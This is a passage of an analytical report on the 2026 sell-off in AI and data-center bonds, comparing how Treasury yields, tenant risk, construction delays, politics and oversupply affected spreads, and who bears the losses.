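Hyperion's bond traded at about 96 in late July, according to IBTimes UK. The ten-year Treasury yield was then about 4.62 percent, which follows from the terms of Meta's El Paso bond. That bond yielded about 7.5 percent, and The Business Times put its premium over the Treasury at 2.875 percentage points. By 16 October the Treasury yield was 5.08 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Stocktwits Weekly Spread*, an increase of 0.46 points. If Hyperion's spread had stayed exactly the same, its price would have been:

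96 × (1 − 9 × 0.0046) ≈ 92.0

The actual price was just under 92. Treasury yields therefore explain nearly all of the four-point fall between July and mid-October, and investors' opinion of Meta's promise had barely changed. The estimate is rough, because an error of 0.1 points in either Treasury yield would change it by almost a point. But it helps explain why the bond fell to a record low in September on a day when Meta's shares soared.

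Hut 8's Louisiana bond also seems to have held up well. Assuming a level repayment schedule, a price of 94 corresponds to a yield increase of about 0.9 percentage points, and the rise in Treasury yields since late July alone accounted for half of that.

QTS is different because even if its bond had a duration of 12, a rise of half a percentage point in Treasury yields would have lowered its price by only six points. At least half of the loss therefore came from a wider spread, unless Treasury yields were much lower in August than in late July. Treasury yields matter little for CoreWeave. The yield on its 9.75 percent bond rose by 6.5 percentage points between 16 April and 15 October, and a rise of a full percentage point in Treasury yields would account for less than a sixth of that.

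Treasury yields also can't explain why the weakest AI borrowers' bonds kept falling over the next seven weeks. Yields fell to 4.93 percent by the end of October, as Arab News' *GCC bond markets rebound in October as global yields ease* reported, but by early December they were back where they had started, at about 5.08 percent, according to *Rechenzentrums-Anleihen* (2026).

### What investors charged for each kind of promise

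Reuters compared the change in spreads on 110 AI-related bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033 over the three months to the start of December. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports the results. This comparison is much fairer than one based on prices, because spreads exclude the Treasury yield and the bonds have similar maturities.

| Borrower | Increase in spread over three months (basis points) |
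|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (median) | 15 |
| Chipmakers (median) | 30 |
| Black Pearl, a data center that Amazon rents | 61 |
| Data-center projects (median) | 118 |
| Oracle (median) | 178 |
| Galaxy Helios, which CoreWeave rents | 290 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured (median of four bonds) | 557 |

The tenant made the largest difference. Spreads rose 229 basis points more on the project that depends on CoreWeave than on the one that depends on Amazon. *Rechenzentrums-Anleihen* concludes that investors worry more about whether the tenant can keep paying than about the building.

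But the contract and the collateral also mattered. Helios bonds and CoreWeave's unsecured bonds both depend on CoreWeave, yet the Helios spread rose only about half as much. Helios bondholders have a claim on a building that CoreWeave might need even in bankruptcy. The spread on debt from a project with Amazon as its tenant rose 46 basis points more than the spread on direct loans to one of the four strongest companies. Part of that difference presumably reflects the risk that a project will be late or hard to sell.

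These are single projects, so the differences could also reflect their owners, ratings or progress on construction. The Indiana bond matures in 2031, within the range that Reuters studied, but Reuters published no separate figure for it. Alphabet's own spread moved little, as did its peers', so investors had at least not lost confidence in the company backing the Indiana project's rent.

By then, yields on project bonds had diverged, as Goldman Sachs analysts had expected. Craig Nicol of Sona Asset Management told Reuters that investors had become more discerning over the previous six weeks as they came to understand the borrowers' finances and the structure of the debt.

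### Doubts about AI revenue

Reuters attributes the sell-off mainly to fear that AI will not earn money fast enough to justify the borrowing. The research firm Gartner estimates that AI needs to earn $8.5 trillion but will earn $3.6 trillion, or about 42 cents for each dollar needed.

Such a shortfall would hurt companies that depend on AI customers much more than those with other profits, and the spreads fit that pattern. News of OpenAI's revenue shortfall also hurt CoreWeave's bonds, but it came seven weeks after the October fall and can't have started it. Investors in October were acting on a general doubt rather than a known failure by a particular AI developer.

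Anthropic's revenue matters more than OpenAI's to the Indiana bondholders, because Anthropic is expected to use the computers there. Investors can now check Anthropic's finances in the prospectus it has published for its stock-market listing.

### Late buildings and reluctant states

Construction delays better explain the gap between project bonds and the bonds of the companies that rent the buildings. In late November, S&P cut its rating on Edged Compute's secured bonds from BB+ to BB after power transmission delays pushed the opening of its Chicago data center into 2028. Fitch rates the Indiana bonds at the same level, and their holders also carry the risk of delay.

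Tenants can also try to pass on the cost of a delay. Oracle claimed force majeure, a legal excuse for events outside a company's control, to postpone payments on a late data center in New Mexico, according to *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026). Oracle's Michigan campus has a separate contract, but investors in the campus's bonds accepted a thin margin largely because Oracle had promised to pay from a fixed date. They therefore have reason to reread the exceptions to that promise.

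Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Yorkville Ives, estimated in October that 5 to 10 percent of planned projects would never be built, CNA reported. Anyone who had financed one of those projects would face a serious loss, but the share seems too small to justify a large fall in every project bond. The falls were very uneven.

Politics added another source of delay. Several states were considering temporary bans on new data centers. Goldman Sachs estimated that the bans could affect 45 percent of planned US capacity, much of it in Texas, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and were preparing laws on AI and data centers. Two days later, US stocks suffered a record one-day loss of market value, and the average junk bond spread reached 348 basis points, the highest since May 2025. Galaxy's bond fell to 89.25 the same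 day.

The election made the sell-off worse, but most of the prices in the table date from three weeks before it. Investors already knew that voters were angry about data centers, and Ives had cited permits and campaign rhetoric about power prices as reasons to step back.

A moratorium could help some existing bondholders. If states block new data centers, finished ones become scarcer, and their owners can find another tenant more easily. Developers would also sell fewer bonds to compete with the existing ones. Karen Choi, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, expected political uncertainty to affect 2028 and later years more than 2027, because companies had already committed money to projects under way. Meridian Arc has to refinance in 2031, so later rules could matter more to it than immediate ones.

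### Too many bonds

Investors also had more AI debt than they had planned to own. AI companies made up 5.14 percent of the main index of US investment-grade corporate bonds in late October, up from 2.73 percent at the start of 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). Investment-grade AI bonds had an average spread of 148 basis points on 5 November, compared with 77 for the rest of the market.

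Excess supply doesn't fully explain the sell-off, because spreads in the Reuters sample widened least for the biggest borrowers. Hyperscalers had raised $279 billion in 2026, far more than all the data-center projects combined, but their spreads widened by only 18 basis points.

Oversupply is a more convincing explanation for long bonds, which that sample leaves out. PIMCO estimated that AI borrowers accounted for almost half of new long-dated investment-grade debt in the United States. Insurers and pension funds are the main buyers of this debt, and they can lend to other companies instead. KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* reported that by September investors were cautious about AI bonds but were bidding actively for bonds from banks and industrial companies. This probably helps explain why a Microsoft-backed bond did so badly.

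### Was it an overreaction?

Some fund managers thought prices had fallen too far, but Max Frumes of the credit research company 9fin called CoreWeave "the canary in the coal mine" and expected other AI debt to follow it into distress.

By December investors were distinguishing sharply between good and bad projects, which they would not normally do in a panic. This makes the autumn prices look more reasonable than the spring ones, though some may still have been wrong. Brian Therien, an analyst at Edward Jones, pointed out that CoreWeave's bonds were trading like debt rated CCC, well below their actual rating, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). Either the rating agencies were slow to react or investors were too pessimistic, and only CoreWeave's payments over the next few years can show which.

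Weak borrowers outside AI were also paying more. In the market for risky company loans, the average single-B borrower paid 4.03 percentage points above the benchmark rate in October, up from 3.29 in September, according to *Debt Download* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Goodwin. The premium for BB borrowers rose by only about 0.1 points. Some of CoreWeave's trouble was therefore typical of B-rated companies when rates are rising.

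The bonds fell for different reasons. Rising Treasury yields account for most of Hyperion's recent loss, and oversupply may account for much of QTS's. The projects' wider spreads are easier to attribute to delays and doubts about their tenants. CoreWeave faced nearly all of these problems.

### Junk bond sales after April

Data-center developers and neoclouds had sold $37 billion of junk bonds by mid-October 2026, more than four times the total for 2025. Forbes counted these sales from FactSet data, and MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026) reposted the headline figures. According to *KI-Schulden am Anleihemarkt* (2026), the bonds financed 16 projects and made up almost half of the roughly $80 billion of data-center bonds sold that year. The Indiana bond accounted for 15 percent of the $37 billion.

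Most of the bonds were sold early in the year. PitchBook had counted $26.6 billion of AI infrastructure junk bonds by the end of April. If the two counts cover the same kinds of bonds, average monthly sales fell from about $6.7 billion before May to about $2 billion afterwards, so the market for junk-rated builders was shrinking well before prices collapsed.

By September, even a developer with Meta as its tenant, CleanSpark, had to offer investors big concessions to get financing for a data center, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

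Press reports said that AI companies sold no new junk bonds after September. This is hard to confirm because the Forbes total stops in mid-October and a Bloomberg count of at least 18 data-center deals at double-digit yields by 28 October combines bonds with loans. It is also unclear whether sales had resumed by early December. Still, borrowers' behavior is consistent with a near-stop in sales. CoreWeave ruled out more unsecured bonds at current yields, and three companies that build or run data centers or their power supply (Firmus, SB Energy and AirTrunk) postponed their stock-market listings.

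Borrowers that still needed money turned to loans. In October, Volta, a neocloud, sought about $5 billion for a project in Norway with Anthropic's backing. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, reported high interest rates and a provision tied to credit ratings, and took both as signs that lenders were nervous. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer lenders better terms before they could place the loan at a yield of about 11 percent. Interest at that rate is at least $550 million a year, over 50 percent more than Meridian Arc pays on a larger debt.

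### Money for the strongest borrowers

Highly rated companies had no such difficulty. Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond sales worth $67 billion between 29 October and 5 November. By then, hyperscalers had borrowed $296 billion that year, compared with the bank's forecast of $250 billion. On 1 December, Amazon announced plans to raise another $13 billion from convertible notes. CoreWeave also found plenty of lenders for its December loan, because Meta's payments secured it.

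Borrowers could still raise money, but it cost more. Yields on the best-rated data-center bonds rose from under 5 percent at the start of the year to nearly 7 percent in late October. By then, Meridian Arc's 6.25 percent would have been a very good rate for an investment-grade project. Carolyn Campbell, a strategist at Morgan Stanley, thought bond sales would become much harder if yields reached about 8 percent.

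Banks still expect AI companies to borrow more in 2027, although they define AI debt differently:

| Forecast | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2027 | Hyperscalers' own debt | $440 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, 2027 | Investment-grade and junk-rated projects | $300 billion |
| Bank of America, 2027 | AI-related debt, public and private | $685 billion |
| Bank of America, 2028 | AI-related debt, public and private | $531 billion |

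Bank of America expects nearly all of the increase in 2027 to come from private credit, loans that investment funds make directly and usually without a rating. That would ease pressure on the bond market but move more of the risk into loans whose prices outsiders can't see. Goldman's forecasts depend on investors' mood, and Goldman expected some borrowers to have much better access to funding than others. Its 2026 forecast was too low, so a high forecast for 2027 isn't necessarily exaggerated.

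### Who holds the bonds

PIMCO is the most exposed publicly named investor in several of these deals. It bought $18 billion of the $27 billion Hyperion bond, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* (2025), and about $10 billion of the bond for Oracle's Michigan campus. If it paid par for the Hyperion bonds and kept them all, a price of 92 means a paper loss of about $1.4 billion. Most of that loss would fall on the pension funds, insurers and savers who own PIMCO's funds. PIMCO has also said that spreads could narrow if construction slows, and it would profit if they did.

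Other investors own the bonds without having chosen them. An index fund has to buy roughly what its index contains, so it buys more AI debt as AI companies borrow more. This is the only reason the investment firm F/m owns unsecured CoreWeave bonds in one of its funds.

The sell-off has so far done little damage to savers with broad bond funds. A large fund that tracks the junk bond market had lost just over 0.2 percent in 2026 by 14 October, after counting interest. The $37 billion of data-center junk bonds is about 2.5 percent of the US junk bond market, so if all of them lost 10 percent of their value, the market would lose about 0.25 percent. AI companies are a bigger share of the investment-grade market, where a 10 percent fall in their bonds would lower the value of an index fund by about 0.5 percent.

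The larger danger is that the same companies have made financial commitments to many projects. Nikkei estimates that US technology giants have $1.65 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments, eight times the figure of four years earlier and more than the $1.35 trillion of debt on their books, according to Fortune (2026). Many of these commitments are data-center leases, so project bondholders are counting on income from the same obligations that look like hidden debt to shareholders in Meta or Microsoft.

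Investors have started to demand higher returns for lending to companies that make such guarantees. Broadcom, which has backstopped Anthropic's leases of chips and equipment, had the widest spread of the five large chipmakers that Reuters examined, at 123 basis points. The cost of insuring Nvidia's debt rose by 76 percent in the month to early November, to 139 basis points, but was still about an eighth of CoreWeave's. If guarantors have to pay more to borrow, they may offer fewer guarantees to companies like Fluidstack.

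A slowdown in data-center construction would also affect people who own no AI debt. JPMorgan economist Abiel Reinhart warned that it could materially reduce business investment across the economy. Contractors, equipment makers and power producers would lose orders first.

Bondholders who can wait will recover their paper losses if the borrowers pay in full. Low prices become dangerous when a borrower has to refinance at the yields they imply. David Royal, the chief investment officer of Thrivent, said of companies with short-term debt that "you can't refinance it at 15%". Meridian Arc could not refinance even at 13 percent, the yield on Galaxy's bonds in November, because interest on $5.7 billion would come to $741 million a year, well above the $558 million of rent in the earlier example. Its owners would have to find more money or lose their $505 million, and any further loss would fall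 on the bondholders.
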